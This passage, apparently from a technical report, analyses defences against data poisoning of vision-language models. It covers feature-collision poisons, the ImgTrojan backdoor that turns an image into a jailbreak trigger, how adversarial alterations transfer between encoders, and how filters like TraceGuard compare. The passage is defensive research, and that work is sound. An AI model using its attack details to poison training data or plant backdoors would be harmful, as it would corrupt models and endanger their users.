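The closest published test comes from image classification. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied attacks that alter pictures of frogs, correctly labelled "frog", so that their internal features resemble those of a particular airplane. A classifier trained on these pictures mistakes that airplane for a frog.

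Their defence compares each training image with its $k$ nearest neighbours in the classifier's *feature space*, the output of its second-to-last layer. It removes any image whose label is not the most common one among these neighbours. A poisoned frog image has mostly airplanes as neighbours, so its label does not match theirs. An auditor with the target's encoder should detect the same mismatch.

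On CIFAR-10, the defence removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and only 0.6% of the clean images. The attack then failed every time. The researchers had selected poison sets that worked against an undefended model, so these collisions were close enough to do harm.

Checking which class an image resembles was more effective than two simpler methods that check whether it is unusual for its own class. Removing the images farthest from the centre of their own class eliminated 395 of the 800 poisons, and a standard outlier detector eliminated 168.

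In a further test, the attacker surrounded an image with several poisons in feature space without knowing the target model's weights. Peri and colleagues removed all 510 poisons across eight network designs, along with 4.3% of the clean images. A poison can therefore be visible in the target's feature space even when the attacker doesn't know the target's exact weights.

These results support the derivation, but the conditions were favourable. Each image had one of ten clear labels, and every class had many clean examples. The method needs those examples because poisons can otherwise outnumber clean images among the nearest neighbours. As a rule of thumb, $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisons. Peri and colleagues also found that the defence became less reliable when the attacked class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others. Repeating the images of that class solved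 the problem.

A fine-tuning set of 3,500 assorted pictures might contain hardly any of Donald Trump. If it has 50 poisoned pictures with Trump-like encodings, their nearest neighbours could be mostly one another, all with texts about Biden, so they would pass the neighbour test. Repeating the clean pictures would require the developer to know which concept the attacker chose. A vision-language auditor has an advantage because it learned what Trump looks like from other data.

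*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that its poisons resisted the neighbour test better than earlier poisons that surround an image, even though its attacker did not know about the defence. It also warns that attackers could take such tests into account.

*Nightshade* (2023) describes poisoned pairs aimed at text-to-image generators. A typical poisoned picture looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, but its features in the generator resemble those of another animal. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a filter that scored how well image and text match removed 89% of plainly mismatched pairs but only 47% of the Nightshade pairs.

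According to *Nightshade*, the alteration has little effect on the filter because the filter's encoder and the generator's encoder respond to different features. A filter adapted to the features the attack changes might work better, but *Nightshade* leaves this for future work. Automatic captions failed for a similar reason. BLIP, a captioning model, usually described the visible animal and so reproduced the text the attacker needed.

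Another result in *Nightshade* weakens the case for sharing. One filter used a clean pretrained generator to compute the training loss of each pair and removed the pairs with the highest loss. Recall was again only 47% at a 10% false-positive rate, even though this method should find pairs that the model under attack predicts poorly. Many clean pairs from the web also have a high loss. On average, 159 of 300 poisoned pairs remained, enough for the attack to succeed.

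The same problem could affect a vision-language auditor that reduces a long text to one number. In the example above, the word "Biden" has a loss of $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ if the encoding looks like Trump and $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$ if it looks like Biden. In a text of 60 words, this difference raises the average loss by only about 0.06. The auditor would need to examine the important words separately.

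Examining the images without their texts is also not enough. *DPOison-VL* (2026) concerns preference data, from which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Even the best of the filters that used frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 encoders to find suspicious images did little better than random removal. This is unsurprising if the attack works like a feature collision. A picture of Biden that is encoded like an ordinary picture of Trump has a normal encoding, so only its combination with the text is suspicious.

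Li and colleagues tested filters against Shadowcast using several encoders, but not LLaVA-1.5's ViT-L/14 encoder. Their default ViT-B/32 similarity filter found none of the poisons, as the derivation predicts for an encoder that the alteration barely affects.

The paper also tests attacks that try to hide the mismatch between images and texts from the filter's encoder. Hiding it can make an attack useless, but does not always do so. For MP-Nav, an attack related to Shadowcast, it cut the filter's recall from 100% to 75%, but also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 94.3% to 3.9%. For Text-Guided Backdoor, recall dropped to 16.9%, while the unfiltered success rate fell only from 26.5% to 14.8%.

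### When the text fits the encoding but not the picture

An attacker can also do the reverse, altering a photograph of a cat so that the target's encoder represents it as a dog, and adding the caption "a dog". A person can see that the caption is false. An auditor with an unrelated encoder rejects the pair if that encoder still represents the image as a cat, but an auditor with the target's encoder accepts it because the image is encoded as a dog.

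Here the shared encoder hides a false caption, as the simple rule predicts, but the pair has little effect on the target. Because the target's encoder is frozen, the pair trains the target almost exactly as a correctly captioned photograph of a dog would. The target correctly learns to connect dog-like encodings with the word "dog". It may still call the altered cat a dog, but that weakness was in the encoder before training.

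This reassurance depends on the encoder staying frozen. If the developer trains the encoder too, it can learn from the false caption, for example that a faint pattern on a cat means "dog". The pair may also do harm if the developer reuses the data for a model with a different encoder, because for that model it's a picture of a cat with a wrong caption.

A similar argument applies to automatic repair. A captioning model that shares the target's encoder might give a Shadowcast picture of Biden a new caption about Trump. The caption would look wrong to a person, but it would match what the frozen target receives and so remove the harmful association. In *Nightshade*, by contrast, BLIP's captions described the pictures correctly and preserved the poison. No study discussed above tested repair with a shared encoder. The repaired data would also be unsuitable for other models.

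### ImgTrojan: an ordinary picture as the trigger

In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) attacked vision-language models without altering any image. They replaced the descriptions of a few ordinary training pictures with a *jailbreak prompt*, text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The model learned to produce this text when asked to describe one of those pictures, which made each picture a backdoor trigger. An attacker could upload one, ask for a description and then make a harmful request with the jailbreak prompt already in the conversation.

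The main target was LLaVA-1.5, and the training set contained about 9,200 images with detailed descriptions. With one of two jailbreak prompts, a single poisoned image led to harmful answers for 60.0% of test requests, and 92 poisoned images raised the rate to 83.5%. A model trained on the clean data gave harmful answers to 8.8%.

These rates are uncertain because they varied with the jailbreak prompt and the judge. With the other prompt, one poisoned image had no effect and 92 led to a rate of 28.1%. The 60.0% and 83.5% rates came from using ChatGPT as the judge. Llama Guard, a model made to recognise unsafe content, gave 80.0% and 44.6% for the same two rates.

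This attack works without changing the vision encoder, which stayed frozen throughout. When Tao and colleagues trained only the connector, the rate for the stronger prompt was 22.3%, compared with 65.2% when they trained only four middle layers of the language model. The target needs an encoding that lets it recognise the picture again, and almost any working encoder provides one.

It therefore makes little difference whether the auditor shares the target's encoder. A person who reads the pair can see that the text does not describe the picture, and a vision-language auditor should detect this too if instructed to compare the two. An auditor that only looks for altered pixels would find nothing, because there are none. Reading the text alone might be enough, since an instruction to ignore safety rules does not belong in an image description.

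Tao and colleagues also tested whether a similarity filter would stop the attack. They added the original description after the jailbreak prompt and scored the combined text with CLIP ViT-B/32. About 78% of these pairs passed a common threshold. This is only limited evidence about the original attack, in which the jailbreak prompt replaced the description completely. Training a model on the combined texts also gave a success rate of only 17.1%, compared with 83.5% for complete replacement.

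The filter still has a weakness, because an overall similarity score can be high when part of a text fits the image, even if another part is harmful. A better auditor would check each statement and look for any text with a purpose other than description.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes a related problem in the training data of image generators. The attacker adds small logos to pictures so that the generator will later produce the logos without being asked. The logos are visible, and the captions remain true. Adding the logos barely changes the images' CLIP alignment scores, and GPT-4o rejected the altered pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected clean ones. People also missed most of the altered pictures, but people and GPT-4o easily found logos pasted in at random.

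In this case, there is no false statement to find. The caption "a backpack on a bench" is still correct if the backpack has a small logo. An auditor could describe each logo it finds, but one picture with a logo is normal. The logo is suspicious because it appears in many unrelated pictures, and an auditor that keeps no record of earlier pairs cannot detect that, whether or not it shares the target's encoder.

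### Plainly mismatched pairs

If an unaltered photograph of a cat has the caption "a dog", the person and both auditors have the evidence they need to detect the mismatch. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) found that filtering the data before training could defeat the paper's own attack, because the attack relied on such mismatches. The filter in *Nightshade* also performed well on mismatched pairs.

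Li and colleagues report similar results for CLIP. A ViT-B/32 similarity filter removed every poisoned pair in an attack that gives selected photographs false captions, and 97.4% of those in an attack that also adds a visible patch. It removed fewer than 5% of the clean pairs in each test.

VDC was less consistent on the same two attacks. It found 98.4% of the pairs with patches but only 32.0% of those with false captions and no patch. Because it also removed 31.0% of the clean pairs in the second test, its recall there was hardly better than chance. An auditor can miss even an obvious mismatch if its questions or scoring rule don't suit the data.

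For these pairs, sharing an encoder is a disadvantage only if the encoder cannot distinguish the true content from the false. CLIP easily separates cats from dogs, so if a caption calls a cat a dog, an auditor that uses CLIP should reach the same verdict as one with a different encoder. If the caption misstates which way the cat faces, the choice of encoder matters more, because CLIP can miss that difference.

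### The cases compared

The table assumes that the target's encoder is frozen and intact, that the auditor compares the text with the image, and that an alteration made for the target's encoder does not affect the unrelated encoder.

| Poisoned pair | What a person sees | Auditor with an unrelated encoder | Auditor with the target's encoder | Effect of sharing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
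| Feature collision with true text (Shadowcast) | A true description | Accepts | Should find a mismatch | Helps | Derivation, with support from image classifiers |
| Altered image whose text fits only its encoding | A false description | Rejects | Accepts | Hides the pair, but the target learns little that is false | Derivation |
| Ordinary image with a jailbreak prompt (ImgTrojan) | A text that does not describe the image | Rejects if asked about the whole text | Same | Little or none | Similarity filter tested, full auditor not tested |
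| Small added logo with a true caption | A true description, with a logo that is easy to miss | Usually accepts | Probably the same | Probably none | Tests with people, CLIP and GPT-4o |
| Plain mismatch | A false description | Rejects | Rejects | Little or none | Several filter tests |
| False detail that the target's encoder does not record | A false description | Rejects if its encoder records the detail | Cannot tell | Hides the pair | Derivation, with support from tests of blind spots |

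The two auditors disagree about both kinds of altered image, which can be useful to a developer who runs both. However, the assumption that the alteration does not affect the unrelated encoder is only approximately true. Shadowcast images made for InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 also worked against LLaVA-1.5, although less well, so their alterations must have changed the output of an encoder they were not designed for. To the extent that this happens, an auditor with a different encoder can also detect part of the mismatch.

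## How far altered images carry over from one encoder to another

An auditor with a different encoder adds evidence about an altered image only if the alteration does not mislead both encoders in the same way. The previous section's comparison of poisoned pairs assumed that an alteration made for the target's encoder does not affect an unrelated encoder. Transfer experiments show that this assumption ranges from almost exactly true to badly wrong.

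### Why an alteration can affect a second encoder

Suppose an auditor computes a score $s_G(x)$ with its own encoder $G$, and an attacker has added a small change $\delta$ to the image to mislead some other encoder. To a first approximation, the auditor's score changes by

$$s_G(x+\delta) - s_G(x) \approx \nabla s_G(x)\cdot\delta = \lVert\nabla s_G(x)\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta.$$

The gradient $\nabla s_G(x)$ measures how sensitive the score is to each colour value, and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the alteration. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values. In a space with that many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, and $\cos\theta$ is typically around 0.002. If two encoders responded to unrelated patterns, an alteration made for one would barely affect the other. Strong transfer therefore suggests that they respond to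 some of the same patterns.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, list design, training objective and training data as things that two models may share. There is some direct evidence that the data matter. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found that alterations made on encoders trained with aerial and satellite images look like such images.

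Alterations may also carry content that many encoders recognise. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, turned random noise into an image that several CLIP models matched with the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The image contained a figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words. The researchers conclude that their alterations work at the level of concepts and should affect any model whose encoder represents images much as CLIP does. But this image did not have to resemble an existing photograph, so it is only indirect evidence about small alterations.

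According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an alteration transfers to a second model only if it changes the output of that model's encoder and the change carries through the connector and language model to the answer. A low transfer rate can result from a failure at either step.

### Untargeted and targeted transfer

Transfer is *untargeted* if the second model's description of the image gets worse, and *targeted* if the description contains what the attacker chose. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat to resemble a dog and the second model reports a sofa, the transfer is only untargeted. "Targeted" here refers to the attacker's aim, not to the target, which is the model that will train on the data.

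Researchers often express untargeted transfer as a relative loss,

$$\frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $s$ is a score such as accuracy or CIDEr. For targeted transfer they usually count the images for which the chosen content appears. The *size* of an alteration is the largest change to any colour value on the scale of 0 to 255, so Shadowcast's alterations had a size of at most 8.

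### Evidence for strong transfer

Hu and colleagues gave an early demonstration with a method called Patch Representation Misalignment. They altered images using a single public CLIP encoder, then tested them on more than 20 CLIP-based models to which they had no access. Alterations of size 8 made the models substantially worse at all four tasks tested: outlining objects, locating them, writing captions and answering questions. This held even for models whose encoder had a different design from the one used to alter the images. All the attacks were untargeted. Because every model had some connection to CLIP, the results show that a weakness can spread within a family of encoders, but not whether it spreads beyond one.

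Huang and colleagues took on a harder task, which was to find one fixed pattern, with a size of 12, that would mislead many encoders on any image. They tested it on nine encoders not used to make it, including SigLIP, an EVA encoder and MetaCLIP. Each encoder classified images by comparing them with the names of the possible classes. A pattern made on one encoder reduced accuracy by an average of 48.4%. The loss rose to 69.2% with a pool of 16 source encoders and to 75.6% with 64.

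The same patterns did less damage to complete vision-language models. With the pool of 64, the CIDEr score on a standard set of photographs fell by 29.6% for LLaVA and 64.1% for BLIP-2, the predecessor of InstructBLIP. With one source encoder, the drops were 9.4% and 18.9%. An attacker who poisons training data can tailor each alteration to its image, so these figures may understate the risk.

Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models and recent open ones, treating their encoders as unknown. They altered images using only a set of public CLIP models and a technique that is about ten years old. In one experiment, they altered photographs of ten famous people so that each person resembled each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. The alterations had a size of 8. They then asked four models who was in the picture. They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because those models refuse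 to identify people.

| Model | Named the real person | Named the attacker's choice | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.2 | 4.4% | 54.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 12.2% | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4% | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 22.2% | 62.2% |

The alterations prevented a correct answer for 84–96% of the images but produced the chosen name for only 22–54%. Pairs of the same gender transferred better than mixed pairs, although ten people are too few to draw firm conclusions.

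Another experiment is closer to data screening. The researchers altered explicit photographs so that CLIP would represent them as dolls or teddy bears. Two commercial explicit-image detectors flagged the originals with high confidence but classified the altered versions as neutral. Three image generators that had refused to turn the originals into cartoons accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests with altered versions, depending on the generator and the toy.

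Zhang and colleagues summarise these two experiments as success rates of 22–100% across six models, but this range combines different kinds of success. The lowest figure counts cases where a model gave one particular wrong name, while the highest counts cases where a model simply overlooked the explicit content.

A third experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers altered eight photographs of historical events to match the words "fake news" and asked six models whether the pictures were authentic. The rate of "fake" answers ranged from 37.5% of trials for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. Some of these answers may have been based on visible traces of the alteration, which are real evidence that a picture was altered.

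### Evidence for weak transfer

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered images to make an encoder's patch vectors differ as much as possible from the originals. When they used the encoder of mPLUG-Owl2, an open vision-language model, alterations of size 16 reduced that model's CIDEr score from about 132 on clean images to 9.1. The same altered images reduced other models' scores only slightly, from 115.5 to 114.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 138.5 to 131.8 for Qwen-VL.

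The result was similar with Qwen-VL's encoder as the source. Qwen-VL's score fell to 19.3, but mPLUG-Owl2 still scored 128.3 and LLaVA-1.5 scored 119.4. A few scores were slightly above the scores on clean images, probably because this test used a different sample of photographs.

Qwen-VL's encoder is a large variant of CLIP, so belonging to the CLIP family does not by itself guarantee that altered images carry over. Mei and colleagues suggest that developers of large models adapt the encoders so heavily that their features no longer resemble those of the public versions. In a two-dimensional plot, the patch vectors of LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL formed separate clusters. This fits the explanation, but the vectors could also separate if the encoders represented the same information in different formats.

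*Grounding-Driven Attack* suggests that transfer may also be weak because encoders give weight to different parts of an image. The researchers marked the 20% most important patches for each model, then divided the number marked for both models by the number marked for either. This overlap was 0.156 between SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.095 between SigLIP and the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.04/0.36 = 0.11, so these values are close to chance.

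The overlap between LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP ViT-L/14 was also only 0.112, even though LLaVA-1.5 contains that encoder. The measure therefore reflects how the language model uses the image as well as how the encoder represents it. Low overlap does not rule out transfer, because Mei and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score from 115.5 to 3.7 with images altered using only CLIP ViT-L/14.

CroPA, a 2024 attack, is meant to mislead a model whatever the user asks about the image. In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiments and added a version that also acts on the vision encoder. Images altered with this version on BLIP-2 misled InstructBLIP, which has the same type of encoder, in 69% of tests. The rate was 53% for LLaVA and 23% for OpenFlamingo.

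These rates are for untargeted transfer. Mittal and colleagues observed that targeted transfer was notably higher between models with similar encoders, but they give no rates. The original CroPA paper found transfer of only 6–8% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, so an alteration does not always carry over, even between closely related encoders.

Encoder similarity doesn't explain all of the CroPA results. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP ViT-L/14, yet images altered on OpenFlamingo misled LLaVA in only 10% of tests. Mei and colleagues altered images using only this encoder and cut the CIDEr scores of both models by more than 95%. CroPA fits its alterations mainly to a model's final answers, so an alteration fitted to one language model may have little effect on another even if the encoder is the same.

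### What explains the different results

How well an altered image carries over depends partly on the size of the alteration. In the experiment with famous people, targeted success was close to zero for all four models at size 4 and much higher at size 16 than at size 8. Larger alterations are also easier to see, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even alterations of size 4 or 8 can leave visible traces in high-resolution pictures.

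The number of source encoders matters too, as the results of Huang and colleagues show most clearly. Going from one encoder to 16 added 20.8 percentage points, and going from 16 to 64 added only 6.4 more. An alteration made on one encoder can exploit that encoder's peculiarities, but one that works on 64 has to rely on something they have in common.

How well alterations carry over also depends heavily on the attacker's aim and the question put to the model. A model can fail to identify the person in a photograph and still write a good caption about a man in a suit. This may partly explain why alterations made with several CLIP models stopped Qwen 3.6 Plus from naming the right person in 88% of cases, whereas larger alterations made with one CLIP encoder lowered the older Qwen-VL's CIDEr captioning score by only 5%. The two experiments also used different models and different methods of altering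 the images, so they do not isolate the effect of the question.

How well alterations transfer also depends on the direction. Huang and colleagues found that alterations made on convolutional encoders, an older design, worked poorly against Vision Transformers, while those made on Vision Transformers did transfer to convolutional encoders. A developer therefore cannot look up a single transfer rate for a pair of encoders. A useful measurement would test the developer's own auditor and target, with images altered on the target's encoder and the questions the auditor will use in practice.

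### What transfer means for an auditor

If an alteration works as intended on the target's frozen encoder, the auditor's encoder may represent what a person sees, the attacker's chosen content, or something else. The table shows how an auditor that compares text and image should respond in each case.

| What the auditor's encoder represents | Text is true of the picture (clean-label collision) | Text fits only the altered encoding |
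|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | Accepts | Rejects |
| Something else | Probably rejects | Probably rejects |
| The attacker's chosen content | Rejects | Accepts |

When an alteration transfers to the auditor, it reveals a clean-label collision, because text that describes the original picture doesn't match the altered encoding. If the text was written to fit the altered encoding, transfer hides the pair only if the chosen content comes through. Partial transfer helps the auditor detect both kinds of pair, because neither text matches a garbled picture.

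The experiment with famous people gives a rough estimate of how many pairs an auditor would accept. Suppose the 90 images were each paired with a text for training, and the auditor named the person on its own, then compared its answer with the text. The four models would accept 4–16% of the pairs if the texts gave the real names, and 22–54% if they gave the names the attacker chose. An auditor that only had to confirm the name in the text might accept more in both cases.

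These figures probably overstate how well clean-label collisions transfer. Zhang and colleagues wanted their alterations to transfer, but an attacker who knows the target's encoder needs to mislead only that one. The less the alteration affects other encoders, the more likely an auditor with a different encoder is to accept the pair.

A model is harder to attack when the attacker does not know its encoder, because the alteration must work on encoders the attacker has not seen, as some Shadowcast images did. The auditor's encoder may be among them, so the transfer that makes the poison effective also makes it easier to detect. Developers who disclose that they use a public encoder give up this advantage.

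When a pair's text fits the altered encoding, the attacker instead wants the alteration to transfer, because it has to mislead the auditor as well. But such a pair does little harm to a target with a frozen encoder, so when alterations transfer to an auditor with a different encoder, the failures they cause are mostly the less harmful ones. An exception is content that the developer wants to exclude regardless of its effect on the target, such as the explicit photographs in the experiment above.

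The wording of the audit prompt can limit the damage from transfer. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of the painkiller Tylenol to resemble the acne drug Roaccutane and asked Grok 4.2 whether the medicine was safe during pregnancy. Grok's long answer named Roaccutane, so anyone who could read the box could spot the error. When the prompt asked for a single sentence, the answer was just as wrong but gave no such clue. An auditor that first describes the image in detail gives a developer more to check than one that only answers yes or no.

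Legible text in an image makes alterations less effective. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. For pictures of medicine boxes, they needed an alteration size of 32, and even then the models' responses often mentioned the original text. Screenshots, documents and labelled products may be harder to poison in this way than ordinary photographs.

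Models can also detect that an image has been altered and still be misled by the alteration. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT an image of a woman next to a version altered to resemble a man. All three answered that the images did not show the same person, but when asked which image had been manipulated, they all chose correctly and pointed to visible noise. The experiment does not show whether they would have detected the noise without the original for comparison, which developers screening training data seldom have.

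The results of Mei and colleagues also bear on similarity filters, which compare summary vectors. In a test with CLIP ViT-B/32, alterations of size 4 aimed only at the patch vectors cut average classification accuracy from 58.8% to 7.3%. That classification relies on the summary vector, so attacking the patch vectors can also strongly disturb the summary vector. This makes it more plausible that a similarity filter using the target's encoder would detect a Shadowcast pair. However, the test was untargeted, so it did not show that the summary vector moves towards the attacker's chosen content.

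### Would a robustly trained encoder make a better auditor?

Researchers have trained some versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, such as FARE and TeCoA, to resist altered images. Mei and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 models that used the ordinary encoder, FARE or TeCoA, using alterations of size 8. The table gives the CIDEr scores.

| Images | LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
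| Unaltered | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| Altered on ordinary CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| Altered on TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| Altered on FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Alterations made on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on the robust encoders, but those made on the robust encoders also worked on ordinary CLIP and transferred better to other models. At size 16, alterations made on FARE reduced the score of MiniGPT-4, which has a different encoder, from 96.7 to 8.9, while those made on ordinary CLIP reduced it only to 55.2. Qwen-VL's score fell from 138.5 to 101.4 with alterations made on FARE and to 131.2 with those made on ordinary CLIP.

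Mei and colleagues attribute this to differences in which patterns affect each encoder. Ordinary CLIP is sensitive to faint patterns that don't affect other encoders. A robust encoder is insensitive to most of these, so an alteration can mislead it only by changing features that many encoders use. Their measurements support this explanation, since alterations made on FARE changed ordinary CLIP's patch vectors far more than alterations made on CLIP changed FARE's.

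Suppose the target uses ordinary CLIP, the auditor uses FARE, and the attacker alters the images using ordinary CLIP. The auditor should then represent each image much as a person sees it. It would reject a false caption that fits only the target's encoding of the altered image, but it would accept a Shadowcast pair, whose caption matches what a person sees. A robust auditor is worse than one that shares the target's encoder at catching Shadowcast, the more harmful of the two poisons.

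Robust training also hurts performance on unaltered photographs, where LLaVA scored 13.1 points lower with FARE and 27.2 points lower with TeCoA than with ordinary CLIP. An auditor with such an encoder may miss more accidental errors, which make up much of what it has to catch.

A robust encoder is more promising when used alongside the target's encoder on the same image. An auditor with the target's encoder would describe a Shadowcast picture as Trump, while an auditor with FARE would describe it as Biden. This disagreement reveals the alteration whichever name is in the text. An attacker could avoid the disagreement by making the alterations on the robust encoder, but the FARE auditor would then also tend to represent the picture as something other than Biden and reject the text that correctly names him. No study discussed here has tested combining the two encoders in this way on poisoned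 training data.

Random changes to the image might provide a similar second view without another encoder. Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to altered images before an ordinary LLaVA-type model processed them. The model's performance on these images rose from near zero to about the level of robustly trained models, with little loss on clean images. The attacker knew everything about the model but did not know about the transformations.

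An auditor with the target's encoder could therefore describe each image twice, once as it is and once after a random transformation. If the description changes, for example from Trump to Biden, the image should be examined further. Describing only the transformed image could hide a clean-label collision, because the transformation may restore the description a person would give. The transformations would also need to be stronger than the resizing, cropping and JPEG compression that Shadowcast largely survived, but stronger transformations are more likely to change the descriptions of clean images too.

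## What detection tests show, and how results change with the encoder

Filters that judge each image-text pair on its own miss most of the subtle poisons tested on them. A filter that compares pairs with one another can catch nearly all of these poisons with one encoder but may catch almost none with another.

The main evidence is a comparison that Li and colleagues published in September 2026 alongside their own filter, TraceGuard. They ran four filters on 19 poisoned datasets. Eight of the datasets contain attacks on CLIP-style models, which match images with texts, and nine contain attacks on vision-language models during fine-tuning. The attacks in the last two come from image-only training, so the researchers added a short text containing the class name to each image.

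The CLIP similarity and VDC filters judge each pair on its own. Detect-CLIP looks for unusual encodings, and TraceGuard compares each pair with similar pairs in the dataset. The table gives mean results over all 19 attacks and recall for three of them. MP-Nav strengthens attacks like Shadowcast by selecting which concepts and images to poison, and BadCLIP++ plants a backdoor in a CLIP model.

| Filter | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate | Shadowcast recall | MP-Nav recall | BadCLIP++ recall |
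|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP similarity | 36.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% | 14% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% | 50% | 10% | 6.3% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CLIP similarity caught more than 93% of the poisons in six attacks and less than 27% in the other thirteen, so its mean is not typical of its results. VDC's mean combines similarly split results. In the nine attacks on vision-language models, its recall averaged 22.7% and its false-positive rate 15.3%, which is only slightly better than removing pairs at random.

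On Shadowcast and MP-Nav, VDC did worse than random removal. It discarded 23.4% of the clean pairs in both datasets, but only 14% of the Shadowcast poisons and none of the MP-Nav poisons. The way Xu and colleagues wrote the Shadowcast texts may explain this. LLaVA-1.5 described each unaltered photograph, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the description to emphasise the attacker's concept. A text that one vision-language model produced from a picture is likely to pass a check by another, perhaps more easily than many clean descriptions would.

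Some of these figures are based on few examples. Every recall figure for MP-Nav is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the dataset had about 20 poisoned pairs.

Li and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data. VDC lowered Shadowcast's success rate by only 0.17 percentage points, while TraceGuard lowered it from 97.2% to 0.2%. The model trained on TraceGuard's filtered data lost 18.8 points on its normal task. The loss was about as large when the researchers removed only the poisoned pairs, so wrongly removed clean pairs were not the main reason.

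### VDC on labels and on captions

VDC did much better in Zhu and colleagues' tests on mismatched labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they tested it on 100 ImageNet classes and a set of ten dog breeds. VDC caught an average of 99.9% of backdoor poisons in the ImageNet classes and 98.7% in the dog set, with false-positive rates of 1.6% and 4.1%. It also found 92–99.6% of accidentally wrong labels across the three datasets.

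A plain similarity filter with CLIP ViT-B/32 did much worse than VDC in the same study. It caught 70–83% of the backdoor poisons on the 100 classes but at most 12.5% on the dog breeds. VDC used a different encoder and added a language model and a list of questions, so the comparison does not show which of these made the difference.

VDC can still find mismatches when the text is a caption. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it caught 86–99% of the poisons in six attacks. However, it also discarded much more clean data, removing 31% of the clean pairs in each of the five datasets drawn from CC3M, a collection of web images with captions.

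A class label names the main object in the picture, so a question based on it usually has a clear answer. But a web caption may mention a place, event or mood that the picture doesn't show, and VDC can then reject the pair even though nobody tampered with it.

### How TraceGuard compares a pair with its neighbours

Poisoned pairs must act together to change the target model, and TraceGuard looks for signs of this combined influence. It computes six features from frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 encoders, without training the target model.

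One of the features is *Neighbor Support*. Let $e_t(t_i)$ be the encoding of the text in pair $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $N_x(i)$ contain the $k$ other pairs whose images are most similar to image $i$. Then

$$S_{x\to t}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x(i)} e_t(t_i)\cdot e_t(t_j).$$

A pair's support is the average similarity between its text and the texts paired with the $k$ images nearest to its own. Li and colleagues set $k=10$. If a photograph of a cat has the caption "a dog", its ten nearest images will mostly be cats with captions about cats, so the support is low. A second version starts from the nearest texts and compares their images with the pair's image.

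Neighbor Support alone would not have exposed Shadowcast, because the median poisoned pair had slightly more image-to-text support than the median clean pair. The poisoned images are probably one another's nearest neighbours, which would explain the higher support.

Another feature, *Neighbor Disagreement*, worked much better. It starts from an image-text pair and follows two routes through the dataset. One route goes to the pairs with the nearest images, then from those to the pairs with the nearest texts. The other uses texts first and then images. The feature is large if the two routes lead to different parts of the dataset. At thresholds that flagged 5% of the clean pairs, Neighbor Disagreement flagged 90% of the Shadowcast poisons and CLIP similarity flagged 2%.

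It is unclear how much of this signal comes from the altered pixels. Texts that all stress one concept may resemble one another more than the photographs do, which could cause disagreement even with unaltered images. But Li and colleagues also made weaker versions of Shadowcast, with the same number of poisons and success rates of 10% and 55%. The stronger the attack, the further the poisoned pairs moved from the clean ones on the neighbourhood features, which suggests that the alteration contributes. Testing the same texts with unaltered photographs would help separate the two effects.

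TraceGuard turns the six features into five rankings and, for each pair, counts how many rankings place it in the most suspicious 10%. It uses these counts to select an initial set of between 1% and 70% of the data. It may then replace this set with all pairs that contain a suspicious rare phrase, or with a small group of pairs whose feature values differ clearly from the rest.

The last step, a search for a group that stands apart, can determine whether the filter works. On MP-Nav, the initial set contained 5% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean pairs, while the final set contained all of the poisons and 4.4% of the clean pairs. With the search switched off, the attack succeeded in 96.3% of cases, about as often as without a filter.

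### The encoder-swap test

Li and colleagues repeated the detection test with four other encoders and left TraceGuard's other settings unchanged. The encoders were SigLIP, CLIP ViT-B/16, the convolutional CLIP RN50, and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 has the same design as the default encoder but comes from an independent project that trains its own CLIP models.

The table gives recall for selected attacks, with the false-positive rate in brackets. TrojVLM trains a vision-language model to give a response the attacker chose. C² Attack uses a concept in the image as the trigger for a backdoor in CLIP.

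| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | CLIP RN50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shadowcast | 100% (7.4%) | 2% (5.1%) | 3% (11.3%) | 100% (49.9%) | 100% (7.4%) |
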